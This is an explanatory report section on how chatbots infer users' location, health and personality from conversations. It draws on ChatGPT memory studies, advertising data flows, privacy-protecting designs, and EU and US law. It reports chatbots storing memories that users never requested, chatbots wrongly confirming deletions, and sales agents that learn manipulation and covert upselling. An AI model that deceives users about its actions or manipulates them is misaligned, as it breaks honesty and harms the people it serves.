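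In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models read public Reddit profiles and guess attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a complaint about waiting to make a hook turn suggested that the writer was in Melbourne, which is known for the manoeuvre. Software that strips out names and other explicit details gave little protection. The group later had one model guess the attributes and another rewrite the text that revealed them, over several rounds. This hid more than a commercial anonymisation tool did, but every message has to pass through several models before anyone can send it.

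Several clues that each reveal little can reveal a lot when combined. Suppose that 30 per cent of the provider's customers live alone, so the odds that a customer lives alone are 3 to 7. Ines mentions that nobody was in to meet the engineer, which people who live alone say three times as often as others. She also mentions that only her phone and laptop use the connection, which they say twice as often as others. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 2 to 7, or 18 to 7, and the probability that she lives alone rises to 72 per cent, although she never said so and had no reason to think about it while reporting a fault.

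Personality is much harder to infer than the city a user lives in, and a chat about a router reveals less than one about a relationship. A help chatbot's estimates from a single chat may therefore be poor, but a wrong estimate in a customer's file can still affect how the company treats them. A chatbot that remembers its users can also base its estimates on many chats.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

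The best evidence of what a chatbot keeps comes from people who asked OpenAI for their own data and gave it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and western Europe, who each had at least 100 conversations. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, or about 32 each.

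Users had asked for only 84 of these entries. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without a detectable request. The researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they may have missed some requests that were worded differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

GPT-4o then sorted the entries by content and labelled 28 per cent as containing personal data, as defined in the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law). Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Memory held health information about 35 per cent of the 65 people. These shares are approximate, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. The 28 per cent may also be too low, since the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which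 could include every entry in a named account.

Psychological content was more common. It appeared in 52 per cent of entries and in the stored memories of 97 per cent of the 65 people. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and a third that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and the user had little money.

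Most of the psychological entries were less intimate than these. Dash and colleagues used a broad classification of mental states, and 73 per cent of the entries fell under "desires", which includes hopes and goals but also ordinary preferences, such as liking vegetarian recipes. Only 14 per cent recorded emotions and 11 per cent beliefs.

These entries record what people want, fear and believe, which Dash and colleagues place between passing states and lasting traits. None of them is a Big Five score, but someone could still use them to estimate traits. A program given entries about a user's fear of failure, loneliness and worry over money might assign that user a high neuroticism score, though Dash and colleagues did not test how accurate such a score would be.

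They also report that 84 per cent of the entries were directly grounded in the users' words. That figure measures how many of an entry's words appear anywhere in the user's history. This is a lenient test, because "User likes travelling alone" shares most of its words with "I don't like travelling alone". Only 47 per cent of the words appeared in the message that triggered the entry.

In a stricter test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. For instance, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. Even so, if 9 per cent of entries are doubtful, someone with 32 entries has about three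 doubtful ones.

An accurate memory can still be harmful. If the entry about loneliness is true, it is more useful to a scammer.

### From a list of notes to a running summary

ChatGPT's memory has changed since the researchers collected these entries. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three stages. From April 2024, ChatGPT wrote separate notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which combines information from many past chats. The 2026 version relies on this process and keeps revising the stored information. After a holiday, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went.

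Dash and colleagues counted the separate notes, so their percentages don't describe the new system. The share of memories that users requested is also a less meaningful measure when a program continually rewrites a summary of everything. The new system could be better for privacy because a passing mood may drop out of the summary as it gets older, but it could also be worse because a program that reads a year of chats together can find patterns that no single chat shows.

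OpenAI judges the new memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. None of these criteria covers leaving out things that a user would rather it didn't keep. In one of the company's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip for somebody who prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Knowing this preference improves the suggestions, but most readers would also guess from it that the traveller is an introvert, even though nobody has computed a trait score.

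According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as chats, depending on the user's plan and region. Emails include what other people wrote. If Teresa emails her daughter Ines about her own sleep and Ines has connected her inbox, ChatGPT may use what Teresa wrote, even though Teresa has never used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's policy on sensitive information has become less clear. In January 2026, OpenAI said in its help pages that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues point out that the entries they found are inconsistent with this. In the October 2026 version of the memory page, OpenAI doesn't repeat the statement and warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". OpenAI may well still train ChatGPT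 this way, but users can't rely on it.

### Where a profile can travel

Advertising is the most immediate use for what conversations reveal. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

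OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the company always uses the current conversation to choose adverts, and can also use past chats and memories if users have ad personalisation switched on. OpenAI says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It doesn't list personality among the signals it uses, but its description, "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience", is loose.

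Memories that ChatGPT had already stored could thus be used to personalise adverts. A user who told it about her money worries in 2024 did so almost two years before it showed any adverts. She can switch personalisation off, but only if she knows about the change.

The terms are stricter in Europe. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent for personalised adverts, while generic ones rely on the company's "legitimate interest" and use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. In late October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalised adverts as not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

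OpenAI also says that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. But advertisers can target users by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier, as Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*. An advertiser that already has Ines's email address can therefore target her without getting it from OpenAI.

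OpenAI can also receive information about ChatGPT users from other websites. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put a piece of OpenAI's code on their own sites. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026), a security researcher's blog post, reports that this code sends OpenAI details of the page a visitor is on, along with an identifier tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and checked it against traffic from 936 advertisers' codes. The test shows that OpenAI can link someone's browsing to their chats, but not that it uses the link to choose adverts or build a profile. The captured data also included a field for the user's consent.

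A click on an advert can also reveal something about the user that OpenAI never sends to the advertiser. Advertisers can suggest the kinds of conversation in which an advert should appear. Suppose a broadband company suggests conversations in which people worry about losing their connection, and links the advert to a web page it uses for nothing else. Anyone who arrives there probably had such a conversation. When Ines enters her name to order a backup line, the company can add "worried" to her customer file.

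A company can also use what people tell its chatbot in its other products. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. A remark to the chatbot can then affect what someone reads in a different app, and they are unlikely to notice the connection.

Outside the company, an estimate can do damage because readers take it as a fact about the person:

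- An employer could screen applicants by personality. Some companies already use chatbots that do this in job interviews. An ordinary help chatbot's estimates are barely better than chance, so an employer that bought them would reject many people for traits they don't have.
- An insurer might treat "low conscientiousness" as a sign that a customer won't take her medicine.
- A court can demand records or stop a company from deleting them. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.
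- A thief could sort stolen profiles by loneliness or anxiety to choose whom to call first. Victims can change a stolen password the same day, but traits last for years.

Designers should plan for the possibility that trait estimates from help chatbots will reach employers or insurers, because the company that holds the data may later change its policy, owner or business. Nobody has shown that this happens routinely.

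### What the designer can leave out

The surest protection is to store only how the customer wants to be served, such as "all the steps at once". This reveals far less than a conscientiousness score, since a customer might choose it for many reasons, such as having repaired a router before.

Exact scores can also help identify people whose names a company has removed from its profiles. Someone with another copy of the scores that includes names may be able to match the two. With twelve answers per trait, a BFI-2 score can take 49 different values, so the five traits together allow 49⁵, or about 282 million, combinations, compared with two for a yes-or-no setting. Most people score near the middle and their answers vary from one test to the next, which makes matching harder. Rounding scores to "low", "medium" and "high" reduces the number of combinations to 243, and the agent loses little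 useful information because the estimates are inaccurate anyway.

If the agent needs an estimate, the program can compute it and keep it on the user's own phone or robot. The device then sends the company's server only the resulting instruction, such as to use numbered steps. This works best with a small model. The open models that Dash and colleagues used to predict memories have 20 to 32 billion parameters, which take up roughly 10 to 16 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is more memory than many phones can spare. If the chatbot runs in a data centre, the company still receives every message and could make its own estimate.

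Deleting a user's personality profile when the session ends limits how long anyone can steal it or demand it. If a company has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, a profile kept for ten years has an 18 per cent chance of being in one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). For a profile deleted after 30 days, the chance is below 0.2 per cent. Deletion reduces the risk only if the company also deletes the transcript, because a program can infer the same profile from it again.

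Using examples from only five users, Dash and colleagues got open models to predict from conversations what ChatGPT would save to memory. Two of the researchers rated about 80 per cent of the predictions highly similar to the real entries. When the models wrote a memory for every message, not just the 9 per cent that ChatGPT had selected, the share of memories containing personal data rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent. Anyone who holds the transcripts can therefore build a profile at least as revealing as the one the user deleted.

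The last measure is to bar the use of personality estimates for other purposes. A promise in a privacy policy is weak protection, since the company can rewrite it. It is safer to keep the estimates in a separate database that the sales and marketing software can't open, and to log every attempt to read them. An assessor can test the barrier by creating two fictitious customers who are identical except that one has a very high neuroticism score. If they later receive different offers, the score has reached the sales or marketing software.

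### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers, correct it and delete parts of it. They can also ask the chatbot what it remembers. Sometimes a list of sources below a reply shows which past chat or email contributed to it. OpenAI says that neither the summary nor the list is necessarily complete. Ines can object to an entry she sees, but ChatGPT may have kept other information about her that the summary doesn't show.

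Deletion is more complicated than it looks, because the same detail can exist in several places.

| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the matter less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The conversation disappears from the history | A saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | Mentions in old chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
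| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Turns off memory | ChatGPT stops personalising from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Starts a temporary chat | ChatGPT creates no memories and shows no adverts | The influence of existing memories, unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" at the start |

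To remove one remark about her sleep, Ines would have to delete the saved memory and the chat where she made it, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. She can also use separate settings to stop past chats and memory from influencing adverts while keeping memory for everything else.

For a single sensitive question, an unpersonalised temporary chat is the simplest choice, because it leaves nothing in memory for the user to find later. However, she has to think of it before she starts, and saving the chat turns it into an ordinary one, which memory can use. No control can undo what has already happened, such as a purchase she made because of a well-chosen advert.

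Most customers who contact a company's help chatbot, as Ines did, have none of these controls.

### Rewriting a question before sending it

Users can also reveal less in the first place. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield to help them do this. Before a user sends a message, the tool predicts what ChatGPT might save from it, warns the user if the prediction is sensitive, and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. The chatbot can answer the general question just as well, but the user no longer discloses having the problem.

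The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. One was a model with additional training, and the other was a model given only examples in its prompt. GPT-4o rated the new wording less revealing than the original in 94 per cent of cases for the trained version and in all cases for the prompted version. The researchers' own ratings were similar. They also judged that 87 per cent of the trained version's rewritten questions still got a useful answer, compared with 91 per cent for the prompted version.

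A result of 94 per cent on 36 messages is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 per cent. The comparison was also easy to pass, since the new wording only had to point to the user less than the old wording did. If someone asks how to quit cannabis, a company that links questions to accounts can still infer that the account's owner probably uses it.

Some questions also need personal details. One user in the data gave her age, weight, symptoms and blood sugar level and asked whether she might have diabetes. Asking about the symptoms of diabetes in general would protect her privacy, but the answer couldn't take her blood sugar level into account. Perhaps one rewritten question in ten got a worse answer in this test, and those may be the questions where a good answer matters most.

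The tool has to read every message in full, so users must either run it themselves or trust another company with the information they want to hide. The models took less than half a second per message on the researchers' servers, so speed isn't a problem. Ines could achieve much the same result simply by giving the chatbot the pattern of lights on her router and leaving out how the failure has affected her.

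Nobody has tested whether Attribution Shield, which hides facts, also hides personality. It might help a little by removing remarks about the user's feelings and habits. But removing the word "I" would not make careful, detailed questions look less careful or detailed.

### Pretending to be somebody else

A user who can't avoid a profile might try to falsify it. *How to Trick AI*, by Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues, tested this in 2020 with 21 people, mostly students, and Juji, a commercial chatbot that estimated personality from wording. Each participant chatted with it about a smartphone problem, a holiday booking and a new backpack. The researchers designed the conversation to last about 45 minutes because the chatbot needed around 1,000 words for a solid estimate. Participants then saw their profiles and repeated the conversation while trying to mislead it. The person whose profile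 changed most won €50.

Between them, participants named 41 cues and strategies, including changing their spelling, swearing, replying faster, inventing answers and imagining that they were another person. Each person thought of about ten and used about five. The most common was changing the length of their replies. Some of the effort was wasted, because the chatbot analysed only language, not things like typing speed.

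The disguised profiles differed from the originals by 8 to 10 points out of 100 on each trait, nearly as much as two participants' original profiles would typically have differed from each other. The standard deviations in the original profiles ranged from 6.8 to 10.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random differ on average by 1.13 times the standard deviation, which here is about 8 to 12 points.

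It is doubtful whether the disguise caused the change. No control group chatted normally both times, and a noisy program could have produced differences this large without any deception. The original profiles didn't correlate significantly with participants' BFI-2 scores on any trait, so changes in the profiles don't show that participants hid their personalities. Juji rated everybody high in extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism and low in openness and conscientiousness. Many participants also wrote less than the program needed, averaging 717 words in the first conversation.

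Current language models are harder to mislead. Changing vocabulary can fool a program that relies on word counts, but a model that follows the content may still recognise a worried customer despite the bad spelling. Völkel and colleagues also suggested posting text as slightly distorted images that people can read and machines can't, but today's models read such images well. A language model could help the user by rewriting messages in a uniform, neutral style, though it would have to do so in every conversation, and the chatbot would then have less information for recognising when someone needs a slower explanation.

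Disguising one's personality takes a lot of effort, even when it works. Ten participants called it too exhausting for everyday life, and four said they would forget to do it. Another four worried about losing the benefits of the service. Eleven could imagine disguising themselves in a job interview or at work, but only three in a customer service chat, where they would mainly want the problem solved.

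## Obtaining consent and meeting the law

A company can ask customers for consent before it infers their personality, and in Europe it often has to. Otherwise, customers who want to avoid the inference may have to disguise their personality, which hardly anyone will do to get a router repaired. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written for personality inference in conversation, so companies have to work out their duties from rules on personal data, AI, consumer protection and employment.

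### What the customer has to agree to

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Before the repair starts, Ines's chatbot could ask for consent like this:

> I can estimate from your messages how conscientious you are and use that to decide how much detail to give you. The estimate puts about 46 customers in 100 in the wrong group. I would use the estimate only for this repair and delete it afterwards. If you say no, you will get our standard instructions just as quickly.

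The message gives Ines details that a phrase like "To improve your experience" would leave out: which trait the chatbot would infer and from what, how often it would be wrong, what it would do with the estimate, how long it would keep it and what happens if she refuses.

A company will be most tempted to leave out the error rate. For an ordinary help chatbot the figure is 46, and some customers will reasonably wonder why the company estimates their personalities at all. If a company expects this reaction, that is a reason to stop making the estimate rather than to hide its error rate.

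Specific consent covers one purpose. If Ines agrees to repair instructions fitted to her personality, the company has to ask again before it uses the personality estimate to sell her a backup line. If refusing means losing the repair or waiting longer for it, her consent isn't freely given. The chatbot also has to ask before it scores her opening message, because otherwise it has already done what it is asking permission to do.

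### Four ways of asking

| Design | What the customer does | Does it give valid consent under the GDPR? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in the terms of service | Accepts everything at once | No, because the agreement isn't specific to profiling | Almost nobody reads it |
| Notice in the conversation | Nothing | No, though it helps to fulfil the duty to inform | An upset customer may overlook it |
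| Opt-in question | Answers yes or no before any inference | Yes, if the question is clear and refusing costs nothing | People in a hurry may agree just to get on |
| Visible, editable profile | Reads and corrects the estimates | Not by itself, because the inference has already happened | People may accept wrong estimates |

The evidence against relying on a clause in the terms to obtain consent is strong. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74 per cent skipped it and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service about sharing their data with employers and handing over their first-born child as payment.

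An opt-in is better, but its wording and layout affect how people answer. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when the choice was yes or no than when they had to choose by category or company, and highlighting the "accept" button also made a large difference. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect the design more than what customers want. A chatbot should make "no" as easy to choose as "yes" and not ask again after a refusal.

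An editable profile lets Ines delete a neuroticism estimate based on one bad afternoon. But editing is a weak check on accuracy, because people can find two different profiles of themselves equally convincing, as in the Gemini experiment.

Companies also need to test that deletion works. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, recommends opt-in consent that users can withdraw and memories that they can delete. It advises companies to check that a deleted memory has been erased and that the chatbot hasn't just stopped mentioning it. It also warns that chatbots may wrongly tell users they have carried out a request. A delete button connected directly to the database is safer than relying on the chatbot to confirm the deletion.

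It is best for the company to ask users for consent before it infers their personalities, and then to show them the profile for as long as it keeps it. For people like Teresa, whose memory may fade, the company also has to ask again.

### What people say they will accept

In 2021, Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States. Depending on the country, between 64 and 75 per cent rated personalised services as more acceptable than the data collection they require. Respondents across the political spectrum also objected to the use of sensitive information and to personalised political campaigning.

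REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, reports that people surveyed were particularly reluctant to receive targeted political messages, especially when the targeting used their personality. It gives no percentages, so it is unclear how widespread this reluctance was.

EU law already addresses that objection in political advertising. Since October 2025, it has allowed online targeting only with personal data collected from the people targeted, and only with their explicit consent, according to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. No such general rule covers adverts for broadband.

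These surveys don't show what customers think of a chatbot that adjusts its explanations. A company could find out in a trial by telling customers afterwards what it inferred and asking whether they would have agreed to the inference. If most say no, the company shouldn't rely on a lack of complaints.

### Does disclosure spoil the benefit?

Companies have some reason to fear that disclosing the use of AI reduces sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as skilled employees. When a chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent, and customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the effect may be smaller now.

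The reaction also depends on what the company discloses. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) found that adverts became less appealing when people learned that the advertiser had inferred information about them instead of using what they had stated. Disclosing practices that people considered acceptable did not have this effect, and could even help on a website they trusted. This is a reason to ask Ines how she wants her instructions instead of estimating her conscientiousness.

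The opposite objection is that people ignore disclosure. The experiments with pop-up warnings and heart-rate sensing suggest that telling people about tailoring may do little to protect them, so a company can't justify a manipulative message by saying it disclosed the tailoring.

Both objections can be right, because a notice may put off some customers and fail to protect others. Neither is a good argument for secrecy in customer support, where numbered steps should be just as clear to Ines when she knows why she got them. A company can test whether disclosure makes adapted instructions less effective by giving everyone the same ones, telling only half the customers about the adaptation, and comparing repair times.

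### Personality scores under the GDPR

An estimate of a user's conscientiousness is personal data even if it is wrong. *The Ghost in the Machine* (Kuss and Leenes, 2020) explains that information relates to a person if it is about them, if someone uses it to evaluate or influence them, or if its use affects their interests. Treating one customer differently from another because of the information counts as such an effect.

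Estimating a user's personality is profiling, the GDPR's term for using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of someone such as their interests, reliability or behaviour. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it. Kuss and Leenes think conversational agents could realistically rely on either consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the user's own interests do not outweigh. They argue that a legitimate interest can't justify manipulation, and as a precaution they recommend getting consent for all conversational data, because people's choice of words can reveal their emotional state and personality.

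Their precaution is stricter than the text of the GDPR. A company relying on legitimate interest might argue that adapting the tone of its replies is harmless, but the processing also has to be necessary. The company will struggle to show that it needs a trait estimate if it could ask customers what they prefer. It could also claim that it needs the estimate to fulfil its contract with Ines, but it can repair her connection without one.

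Some personality scores may need stronger protection, though this is open to dispute. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation, and companies usually need explicit consent to use them. Personality isn't on the list, but neuroticism is associated with anxiety and depression, and openness with political views. The EU's Court of Justice has read the list broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that a partner's name could be special-category data because it could reveal someone's sexual orientation.

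On that reasoning, a neuroticism score looks like health data when a company uses it to find anxious customers. But everyone falls somewhere on the neuroticism scale, and a poor estimate from one help chat is far from a diagnosis. The safest approach is to treat a score as health data whenever the company uses it as a sign of someone's mental health.

The GDPR also gives Ines several rights:

- Information: the company must tell her in plain language what it does with her data and why, how long it keeps the data and who receives it.
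- Access and correction: she can get a copy of her estimates and have errors corrected. Since neither side can prove what her true score is, the company should delete an estimate she disputes.
- Objection: if the company relies on legitimate interest, it must stop when she objects unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it profiles her for direct marketing, it must always stop.
- Limits on automated decisions: a program can't by itself make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can have a person review the decision, and can contest it.

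A company can't escape the limits on automated decisions just by having an employee approve a score. According to the European Commission, the Court of Justice held in a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to make the final choice. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract, the court added that people must get an explanation they can understand of how the program used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

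Ines can use most of these rights only if she knows the profile exists, so the duty to inform her is the most important one for covert profiling. A company can also break this duty without her noticing.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned several practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines show how it interprets the bans. Companies that break a ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

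One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company intends none of this. The European Commission says the ban can cover systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, as a sales agent might if its developers reward it for every purchase.

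The Commission calls it persuasion when a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give better support, and manipulation when a company secretly infers emotions to offer a higher-priced product when someone is most likely to buy. The covert chatbot that sold Ines a backup line resembles the second case, but a loss of £54 a year is probably not "significant harm". The Commission also considers how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible, so the result could be different for a large campaign.

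*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of these bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says that their conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. A sale like Ines's may therefore be manipulative without being illegal under the AI Act. It could still breach the GDPR's fairness requirement or EU consumer law, which does not require significant harm. But consumer law usually judges a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, and a message written for one worried customer might not affect an average one. The Commission says that under the AI Act, authorities can consider the effect on a specific person when manipulation is personalised.

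The law separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The European Parliament's draft also listed known or predicted personality traits, but the final law does not. Exploiting someone's neuroticism or impulsiveness therefore breaks this ban only if it also exploits a listed vulnerability. The Commission says this is also true of loneliness, though the ban on manipulation may cover it. Teresa has more protection than Ines because a company that exploits an age-related decline in Teresa's judgement could break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

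The ban on social scoring does mention personality. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A single help chat probably doesn't count as "a period of time", but a year of conversations stored in a chatbot's memory could. An insurer that bought Ines's conscientiousness score from the broadband company and used it to raise her premium could well break the ban.

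The AI Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from their personality traits.

### Deception built into the agent

Kuss and Leenes, writing before the AI Act existed, argued that European law protected people's data but did not address the deception built into a human-sounding agent. Their example was Google Duplex, a phone assistant from 2018 that booked restaurant tables and said "um" like a person. Someone who hears a human voice expects a human listener, not a system that might analyse every word and draw on a large store of data. People who don't know the agent can do this can't guard against it or give informed consent to it.

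The rules on automated marketing calls required callers to identify themselves, but they didn't cover an agent calling to book a table, because that isn't marketing. Kuss and Leenes thought the people who received these booking calls most needed protection, because they had not chosen to use the agent and were likely to know least about it.

The AI Act has since closed part of this gap. Developers must now design AI systems to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies must also tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data, such as a person's voice. The law's introduction lists personality traits as one basis for such categories. A company whose phone agent infers extraversion from a caller's tone may therefore have to disclose this. The AI Act contains no such duty for a chatbot that makes the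 same inference from typed words, so people have to rely on the GDPR.

Kuss and Leenes's argument still has force, because people may confide in a friendly agent even when they know it is a machine. Successful manipulation is also hard to prove, since its targets are unlikely to notice it. The problem is more that outsiders can rarely detect covert profiling than that it is legal in Europe.

### What applies in December 2026

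The EU changed the AI Act's timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerability and social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act's duty to disclose that an agent is a machine | In force since 2 August 2026 |
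| AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Adopted in 2025, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |
| California's law on companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The delay to the high-risk duties covers AI used in employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The delay did not affect the transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. The amendments also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but do not change the bans that concern personality.

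For some AI systems, the new regulation gives the Commission's AI Office new powers to inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to preserve data (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). These powers could expose covert profiling, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million after finding that it lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had inadequate age checks. The case wasn't about personality scores, but a companion chatbot that infers users' traits would also need a legal basis.

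The EU could still change the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including to the rules on automated decisions. An assessor should check the current text before approving a system that depends on those rules.

### American law starts from disclosure

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known case about personality involved the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Users of a Facebook personality quiz were told that their names and other identifying information would not be collected, but their Facebook IDs were. Cambridge Analytica used the data to match personality scores with voter records. In 2019 the FTC ruled that the company had deceived users through this false promise. Inferring someone's personality was not illegal in itself.

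California's privacy law is more explicit. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". A neuroticism score fits this description. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, including those the business made itself. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets about how it made them.

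If Ines lived in California, she could therefore ask for her score and request a correction. Her right to deletion is less certain, because it covers information the company collected from her, and the company could argue that it created the score itself. The law doesn't generally require the company to get her consent before it infers her personality. She gets a notice and can opt out of certain uses, such as the sale of her data, so she has to do more to protect herself than she would in the EU.

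California has also enforced its law against a company that revealed sensitive facts indirectly. The health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million in 2025, partly because it had given advertisers article titles suggesting that readers had been diagnosed with particular illnesses. A company that passes on conversation topics instead of personality scores could create a similar problem.

The state's rules on automated decisions apply when a program replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must give notice before using such a program, explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. Advertising and setting a chatbot's tone don't count as such decisions.

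Neither California's nor New York's law on companion chatbots requires a companion to reveal that it infers personality. California requires operators to disclose that a companion is a machine if a reasonable person might think it human, and New York requires reminders for all users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to take a break for users known to be minors. Its law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to Ines's help chatbot, but it probably would apply to a robot like Teresa's that builds a relationship over months.

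A December 2025 executive order told the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, so companies still have to follow them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### A shop's chatbot that adapts its tone

A clothes shop wants its chatbot to be chatty with extraverts and brief with introverts. In the EU, the AI Act's bans are very unlikely to apply, because a friendlier reply rarely causes significant harm. The chatbot also isn't a high-risk system, but the shop has to tell customers that the chatbot is a machine if this isn't obvious.

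A shop that estimates customers' personality traits from conversation is profiling them under the GDPR. It must tell them about the profiling and have a legal basis for it. Opt-in consent is the safest basis, because the others require the profiling to be necessary, and the shop could just ask customers whether they want brief or detailed answers. In California, the shop needs a privacy notice and must disclose the estimates to customers who ask for them, but it doesn't need consent.

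The shop can avoid most of these duties by not storing traits. If a customer writes that she is in a hurry, the chatbot can shorten its answer and then delete the remark. The shop still handles personal data when it processes her message, but it doesn't keep a judgement about her character.

### A chatbot that infers impulsiveness to sell credit

Suppose a retailer's chatbot estimates which customers are impulsive and offers them a loan when they hesitate over a purchase. In the EU, the retailer can't realistically justify this as a legitimate interest. To get valid consent, it would have to ask customers whether it may judge how impulsive they are in order to sell them a loan, and few would agree.

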